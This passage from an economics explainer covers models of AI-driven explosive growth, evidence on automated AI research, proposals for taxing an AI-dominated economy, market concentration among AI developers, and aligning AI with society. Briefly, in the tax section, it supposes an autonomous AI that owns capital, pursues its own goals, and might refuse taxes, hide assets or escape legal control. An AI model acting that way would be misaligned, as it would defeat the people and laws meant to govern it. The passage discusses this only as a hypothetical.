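Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished so slowly. A task automated there counts five times as much as one automated in production. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter account of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give the ratio as about ten, which doesn't fit these parameters. They also calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, so for most of the way to the threshold, growth would rise modestly compared with what follows.

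If the feedback loops are only slightly stronger than the threshold for explosive growth, output can still take many decades to reach the singularity.

### Six years, or three

The best-known simulation assumes that AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else. The four terms then sum to about 1.3, and the simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years after software research is fully automated. If AI takes over every sector completely, the time falls to one year.

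The three-year figure Korinek mentioned to Cole falls between these two cases. He may have been counting chip design as part of AI research, which would make the loops much stronger, but the interview doesn't include the assumptions behind the number. Until he publishes them, other economists can check only the six-year figure.

Even the six years depend heavily on β_S. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden put the returns to software research, roughly the inverse of β_S, between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 0.4, full automation of software research adds only 0.4 to the sum. The 5% of automation elsewhere brings it to about 0.7, which is too low for growth to explode. They give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. They also assume that software eventually reaches a limit.

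Another reason to doubt the hardware figure is that it is calculated as if all progress in chips came from research within the semiconductor industry, although chipmakers also benefit from advances in materials, optics and software. If hardware research had the same β as research in general, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to about 35%.

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time taken by each round of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Training a model takes time, and building a chip factory takes years. Growth might still be faster than exponential, so Ord's objection counts more against a mathematical singularity than against a period of very rapid change.

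### Bottlenecks

The thresholds above also depend on how the model combines tasks. Davidson and colleagues use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which each task keeps a fixed share of total costs no matter how cheap it becomes. AI that does 13% of tasks therefore stays just as important when there are a trillion AI workers as when there are a million. In practice, people would expect the other 87% of tasks to become the constraint.

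Charles Jones, a growth economist who has moved from Stanford to Anthropic, argues against a rapid explosion mainly on the grounds that production has bottlenecks. He and Christopher Tonetti compare production to a chain whose weak links limit total output. They argue that as AI workers multiply, their work becomes cheap and each additional worker adds less to output, so the growth that AI started gradually slows.

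Korinek and Suh's wage model assumes that tasks substitute for one another half as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas case. Unlimited AI labour in tasks that make up 13% of costs would then raise output by only about 15%, if nothing else changed. In the simple version of the growth model, the same 13% is enough for infinite output.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI can keep taking over new tasks, and that each one removes a bottleneck and strengthens the loops again. If this happens fast enough, growth can still explode. The mathematics is sound, but the outcome then depends on how fast the number of tasks AI can do rises, rather than on the number itself. As in the wage model, if AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth may be very fast but it stays steady. For growth to explode, that fraction would have to keep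 rising, unless technology is also improving in other ways.

Jones and EconTAI's economists agree on much of the mechanism, but they disagree about whether the last human tasks in research, such as running physical experiments, will be automated quickly or only after decades.

### Acemoglu's much smaller number

Daron Acemoglu reached a far lower estimate in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. About 20% of tasks, weighted by their value, were exposed to AI, and he assumed that automating 23% of those would pay within ten years. That left 4.6% of tasks. Experiments with early chatbots suggested labour savings of about 27%, and because labour accounts for only a little over half of costs, the total saving came to about 14.4%:

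0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

So productivity would be about 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.1% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that were easy to learn.

The multiplication is a reasonable way to value a given tool, and it makes every assumption visible. Its inputs are now out of date, since they describe what AI could do in 2023. It also leaves out the feedback loops, and Trammell and Korinek observe that many analyses of this kind consider production but not research. But this omission explains only part of the gap. If AI took over 4.6% of tasks everywhere, the loops in Davidson and colleagues' condition would sum to about 0.35, well below the level needed for explosive growth. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI will be able to do and how soon firms will use it.

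### What the evidence can show

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew at an ordinary pace in the year to the third quarter of 2026, rising 2.1% according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. But Korinek told Cole that AI production has by some measures been growing by more than 2,000% a year, and that investment in AI has multiplied by 2.5 each year.

Both can be true. Growth of 2,000% means 21 times as much output. If the price falls by nine-tenths in the same year, customers spend only about twice as much, and statisticians who miss the fall in price will record only a doubling of output. Much of the output also goes to other businesses. GDP counts what those businesses finally sell, so an AI system that reads a million contracts adds nothing to GDP until a law firm serves more clients or cuts its prices. A large gap between AI output and GDP may therefore be partly a measurement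 error, but it may also mean that much of the extra output has little value.

Trammell and Korinek looked for other early signs, such as a rising growth rate or a surge in computers' share of the capital stock, and found neither. They add that an explosion driven by research would produce few such signs in advance. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it also means that the absence of these signs is little evidence against it.

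Halperin has looked for evidence in financial markets instead. In 2023, he, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so expectations of explosive growth should raise long-term real interest rates. Because rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. This is evidence about investors' expectations and only indirectly about AI.

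AI companies, however, report rapid progress in automating their own research. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel finds such evidence persuasive and, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months.

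Anthropic's 26% measures something different from f_S, so it can't be plugged directly into the condition. In the model, f_S is the share of all software research tasks that AI has taken over, weighted by how much each contributes to progress. Anthropic's figure covers one company, relies on ratings by its own models and includes work that people still supervise. That 26% could also be the easiest part of the work, with people still making the hard choices about what to try next.

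Even taken at face value, 26% would contribute only 0.26 to a sum that must exceed one. Almost all of the rest would have to come from hardware, where AI would need to take over about 15% of research tasks. The companies' figures describe their own research, most of it on software, so they provide little evidence about hardware, the term that matters most.

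## Proposals on taxes, market power and the goals of AI systems

In September 2024, about a year before he launched EconTAI, Korinek set out eight areas in which he expected AGI to cause policy problems. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists them as inequality, education and skills, social and political stability, macroeconomic policy, competition between firms, intellectual property, the environment, and the international governance of AI.

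He traces them to a change in what is scarce in the economy. Before the Industrial Revolution land was scarce, and the population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. Industry then made labour the scarce input, and output in advanced countries has since grown about 20-fold. If machines can do whatever people do, a growing economy can build more machines instead of competing for workers, and labour is no longer the scarce input.

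Korinek and his co-authors have written in detail about taxes, market power and whose goals AI systems should serve. Only the work on taxes dates from after EconTAI's launch.

### Why taxes on wages would raise less

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask how governments would raise money if machines, including robots, could do essentially all valuable work. It is an EconTAI paper because Korinek and Lockwood (2025) listed the initiative as an affiliation when they presented it at the NBER conference. Brookings, which published the paper, states that Korinek held an unpaid seat on Anthropic's advisory council and that the company had no input.

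A tax on wages can't raise more than workers earn, and a higher rate leads people to work less. Let s be the labour share, and let ε measure how strongly people's work responds to after-tax pay. The most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

The table uses an ε of 0.5, so that a 10% cut in after-tax pay reduces work by about 5%.

| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
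|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 45% | 82% | 37% |
| 20% | 91% | 18% |
| 5% | 98% | 5% |

American governments collect about 25% of GDP in taxes. On these numbers, no wage tax could raise that much once the labour share fell below 29%.

Korinek and Lockwood point out that a smaller share of output is not necessarily a smaller sum of money. In the extreme scenario for 2030, workers' total pay is about what it would have been without AI, so a wage tax at the same rate would raise about as much revenue. The government would be poorer only relative to the economy, but it would have far more unemployed people to support.

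### Taxes on spending

Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption while people still do most of the consuming. A consumption tax falls on wealth as well as wages. If the tax is 25%, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance. Taxing wages and existing wealth at 20% would have the same effect.

They prefer this to taxing the normal return to capital, the minimum return investors need to invest. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and a tax takes two-fifths of that. A saver then has 2% less to spend after one year than she would without the tax, and 44% less after 30 years. A consumption tax takes the same fraction whenever she spends the money, so it doesn't penalise waiting.

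A rent is any return above the normal one, and taxing it doesn't discourage investment. Land is the classic source of rents, and Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare-earth deposits, some unique datasets and monopoly profits. It is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Governments today limit taxes mainly because taxes discourage work. In an economy without work, that limit would disappear, and a government could in theory tax consumption so heavily that everyone lived on the same public payment. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a limiting case. In practice, people would evade the tax or do more for themselves, such as by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore set different rates for different goods, and also tax ordinary capital income if consumption taxes couldn't redistribute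 enough.

The Harvard economist Matthew Weinzierl thinks consumption taxes will probably grow but doubts that this would be much of a change. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) notes that most high-income countries already have a value-added tax. He worries more about how governments would spend the money. In the model everyone gets the same payment, and Weinzierl suspects that a basic income on this scale would do little to help societies cope with the loss of work. He would consider subsidising work instead, including work that is now unpaid but that people find meaningful.

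Korinek and Lockwood hold, as Korinek and Juelfs did earlier, that a government should tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook or that go to others. Personal meaning alone isn't enough to justify this, since people who find a job meaningful already have a reason to do it. Weinzierl's proposal therefore needs evidence that people would misjudge what they lose by not working, or that others would lose something too.

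Economists at Google DeepMind have made a similar comparison of policies. The company opened an institute in September 2026 to study what follows AGI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for the institute, evaluates eleven economic policies. A DeepMind research paper with the same title covers 24 policies and favours a negative income tax as the anchor, on the grounds that it is a low-regret choice across futures ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour.

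A negative income tax is a payment that shrinks as income rises. Suppose it is $12,000 for someone with no earnings and falls by 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone who earns $10,000 then gets $8,000, and the payment reaches zero at $30,000. For anyone earning up to $30,000, a basic income of $12,000 with a 40% income tax leaves the same amount of money. Above that, the comparison depends on the taxes that pay for the scheme. DeepMind's choice is therefore closer to Korinek and Lockwood's than it sounds. They differ mainly in what to tax, because a tax on spending also reaches people who live on old wealth and have little income.

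### Harvesting the wealth of autonomous AI

Consumption taxes would fail too if people consumed only a small part of what the economy produced. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI entity that owns all the capital, uses some of the output for its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government taxes the capital, and people live on the revenue. A higher tax gives people more now but slows the growth of the capital that will support them later, so the government's problem resembles deciding how much to harvest from a growing forest.

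In the simplest version, the best tax rate is 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to consumption this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. The rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or its goals.

The 4% tax applies to the whole capital stock, including what was there before, so it takes more than 4% of the growth. If $100 of capital becomes $120 in a year, after the AI's own spending, the government takes $4.80, nearly a quarter of the $20 growth.

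The 4% rate also depends on a convenient assumption about preferences. If people care more about keeping consumption even over time, they will want to bring forward some of their future wealth, and the best rate in the same example rises to about 11%. People receive about $12.70 in the first year instead of $4.80, but the capital grows more slowly, and after about 14 years they receive less each year than they would have under the lower tax.

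Weinzierl asks why an autonomous AI would let anyone tax it. In the model, the AI can't refuse to pay, hide its assets or lobby. Korinek and Lockwood offer other readings in which people keep control. The AI in the model could stand for a few human owners who are so rich that extra wealth hardly raises their consumption, or for an AGI that a government or charity runs. A court could still make those owners pay. Weinzierl's objection still applies to an AI that the law can't control, and in that case the best tax rate hardly matters.

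If people are still in charge, Weinzierl expects taxing capital to be easier than the theory implies. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and company profits. He thinks this is partly because such taxes make the economic system seem legitimate. Korinek and Lockwood agree that corporate tax could be a starting point. But companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the normal return that the harvesting tax is meant to tax.

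### Robots, tokens and shares in AI companies

Korinek and Lockwood judge most proposed AI taxes by whether they fall on consumers or on the tools of production. Suppose a law firm can check a contract using $100 of AI or $105 of other inputs. A 10% tax on AI raises its price to $110, so the firm switches to the other inputs. The economy now uses $5 more in resources to check the same contract, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

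| Proposal | Korinek and Lockwood's verdict |
|---|---|
| Tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process | Suitable once labour income shrinks, for consumers' use only |
| Tax on robot services or digital services | Suitable once labour income shrinks, for consumers' use only |
| Tax on compute or on owning robots | Mainly for an economy that AGI dominates; earlier only if consumption taxes fall short |
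| Sovereign wealth fund | Start before labour income shrinks |
| Windfall clause | Start before labour income shrinks |

A token tax could use the existing VAT system, with exemptions for businesses. It would also let a country without AI companies collect revenue from the AI its residents use. But if businesses buy most of the tokens, exempting them means the tax won't raise much, and the government will have to rely on VAT on whatever those businesses sell.

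The best argument for taxing robots early comes from Korinek and Stiglitz. They argue that when redistribution is costly, a government should discourage technology that replaces workers, so that companies develop technology that helps workers instead. Korinek and Lockwood accept this as a reason, separate from raising revenue, to tax robots, compute or tokens today. They add that the argument no longer applies once labour has lost most of its value, because no realistic change in technology would then restore that value.

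These taxes were still proposals when Korinek and Lockwood wrote. No tax on autonomous AGI can exist yet, because there is no such taxpayer.

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of investments that a government owns on behalf of the public, such as the one Norway has long run with its oil money. Korinek and Lockwood like the idea of a fund that holds shares in AI companies because it works as insurance, paying most in the futures where wages and tax revenue fall most. But share prices already reflect the profits investors expect from AI, so a government that pays the market price gains only if AI turns out more profitable than expected.

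Under universal basic capital, people own the assets themselves. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that the government might restrict sales of these assets. Without such limits, people who needed cash could sell early and have nothing left when wages fell.

A windfall clause is a company's voluntary promise to share exceptional profits widely. OpenAI's history shows the weakness of relying on such promises. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recount in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI's early investors agreed to a cap on their profits, reportedly 100 times the stake for Microsoft's first $1 billion, with any excess going to a nonprofit. In October 2024, after raising money at a valuation of $157 billion, OpenAI committed to a new structure in which the nonprofit would hold only a minority stake. A company gives up little by making such a promise while the windfall is remote, and it has more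 reason to renegotiate as the windfall approaches.

### Why a few companies might control AI

Korinek wrote *Concentrating Intelligence* with Jai Vipra of Cornell University before EconTAI existed. They study foundation models, large models that developers train once on vast amounts of data and then adapt to many uses. Training is expensive and running the model is cheap, so the average cost falls as sales grow.

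Suppose training costs $130 million, the estimated computing bill for Google's Gemini Ultra, and running the model costs $1 per 100,000 tokens, about what OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in late 2024. The figures come from different companies and leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they illustrate the pattern of high training costs and low costs per use.

| Units of 100,000 tokens sold | Training cost per unit | Average cost per unit |
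|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $13.00 | $14.00 |
| 130 million | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 1.3 billion | $0.10 | $1.10 |

A newcomer with 10 million sales can't match the price of a rival with 130 million. If two companies with equally good models fight for the same customers, each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $1, and then neither recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra report that in 2024 prices barely covered running costs. They compare this to the early years of online platforms, when many companies accepted losses hoping to be among the few survivors.

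Spending on computing for the largest models has roughly tripled each year. After three years at that rate, training in the example would cost about $3.5 billion, and sales would have to grow 27-fold to keep the average cost the same. If the market grows more slowly than training costs, it can support fewer and fewer developers. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know which will grow faster.

There are also economies of scope, because one model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays. Some other advantages are weaker than those of a social network, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join and user data isn't the main source of improvement. A newer advantage, which could prove stronger, is that a company with the best internal model can use it to build the next one faster. If its lead keeps growing, the feedback loop behind explosive growth would operate inside a single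 company.

Control of inputs such as chips and data can also give companies market power. Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, while 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production, could let the owner of chips, data or office software shut out rivals. Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's main investor and exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models. Integration can also lower prices, because customers no longer pay a separate profit margin at each stage.

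Changes in the market provided the first good test of the argument. When Korinek and Vipra circulated a draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked company's only 57.7% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months. Meta let almost anyone download and run its Llama models for free, which limits what other companies can charge for work that a free model does well enough.

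High fixed costs had not produced a monopoly in capability, but revenue was much more concentrated. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. Low prices don't settle whether companies have market power, since companies fighting to survive may also sell at a loss. A better sign of market power would be a company's ability to raise its prices without losing customers to a rival or a free model.

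Evidence from 2026 on automated research makes the internal feedback loop a more serious concern than it was in 2024. But Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid gains from automated research. If several leaders speed up together, newcomers will find it harder to catch up, but one leader won't necessarily pull ahead of the others. A small group of dominant companies therefore seems more likely than a single one.

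Korinek and Vipra propose remedies that address the causes of market power. Governments could require companies to share data and some research results, promote common technical standards so that customers can switch easily, and support open-source models. Competition authorities could stop harmful takeovers before they happen and examine exclusive cloud contracts as closely as mergers. If models become as essential as electricity, their owners might have to serve similar customers on equal terms.

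Safety is the most serious objection. Sharing research and releasing models openly helps competitors, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Competition can also push developers to cut corners. Korinek and Vipra concede that if the risks become severe enough, governments may have to sacrifice some competition. Compulsory sharing also gives companies less reason to pay for research, a drawback they give less weight.

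Governments have adopted parts of this programme. The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes data and access duties on the largest online platforms, and its AI Act of 2024 requires developers to disclose more about their models. But a company must meet the Digital Markets Act's criteria for three years before the duties apply, which is a long time in AI. The United States, the EU and China have also subsidised chipmaking, although mainly to secure their own supplies.

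### Whose goals AI systems should serve

More competition wouldn't ensure that AI systems served the public, because competing companies still build what their customers want. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Avital Balwit (2022) separate two problems that people often discuss as one. Direct alignment means that a system pursues its operator's goals, while social alignment means that it also serves everyone else it affects.

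Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a delivery company uses AI to plan its routes, and the system finds a shortcut through a quiet street. The shortcut saves the company $200 a day, but the noise and danger cost the residents $500. The system's direct alignment is perfect because it did what its operator asked, yet society is $300 a day worse off. Better engineering would only make the system better at finding such shortcuts. A $500 daily charge for using the street, or a ban, would make the company choose another route.

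Direct alignment is largely a technical problem, while social alignment requires rules that settle conflicts between people. Korinek and Balwit propose that governments enforce existing laws and norms on the developers and operators of AI, and that societies develop new norms for the systems themselves. Their proposal on enforcement is consistent with Korinek and Vipra's view that liability, licensing and professional rules should apply to AI as they do to people.

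Badly designed liability can make matters worse. Korinek and Vipra cite American hospitals that penalise nurses for overriding an algorithm that turns out to be right, which gives nurses a reason to follow the algorithm even when they think it is wrong.

The street example is also easier than most real cases, because the harm has a price. Nobody has an agreed price for a loss of privacy or a more hostile public debate, and people disagree about which of these matters most. Suppose three equally large groups rank the priorities for a home assistant:

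| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Safety | Low cost |
| B | Safety | Low cost | Privacy |
| C | Low cost | Privacy | Safety |

If two-thirds of people rank privacy above safety, two-thirds rank safety above low cost, and two-thirds rank low cost above privacy, majority voting gives no consistent ranking for a developer to build into an AI system. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every method of combining rankings of three or more options violates at least one of a few modest conditions of fairness and consistency.

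Social alignment may still be possible despite this problem. Legislatures and courts face it too and still produce rules, and there are many harms, such as fraud, that nearly everyone wants to prevent. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers to benefit people other than their customers, but it is far from requiring AI systems to pursue society's goals.

Korinek and Lockwood face the same difficulty in their tax model. They show that a charity running an AGI for humanity's benefit should devote a fraction 1 − β of its resources to human consumption each year, the same 4% as the harvesting tax. The model gives a single figure because it represents humanity as one person with one level of patience, β. People differ in patience, so someone would have to decide whose β to use.
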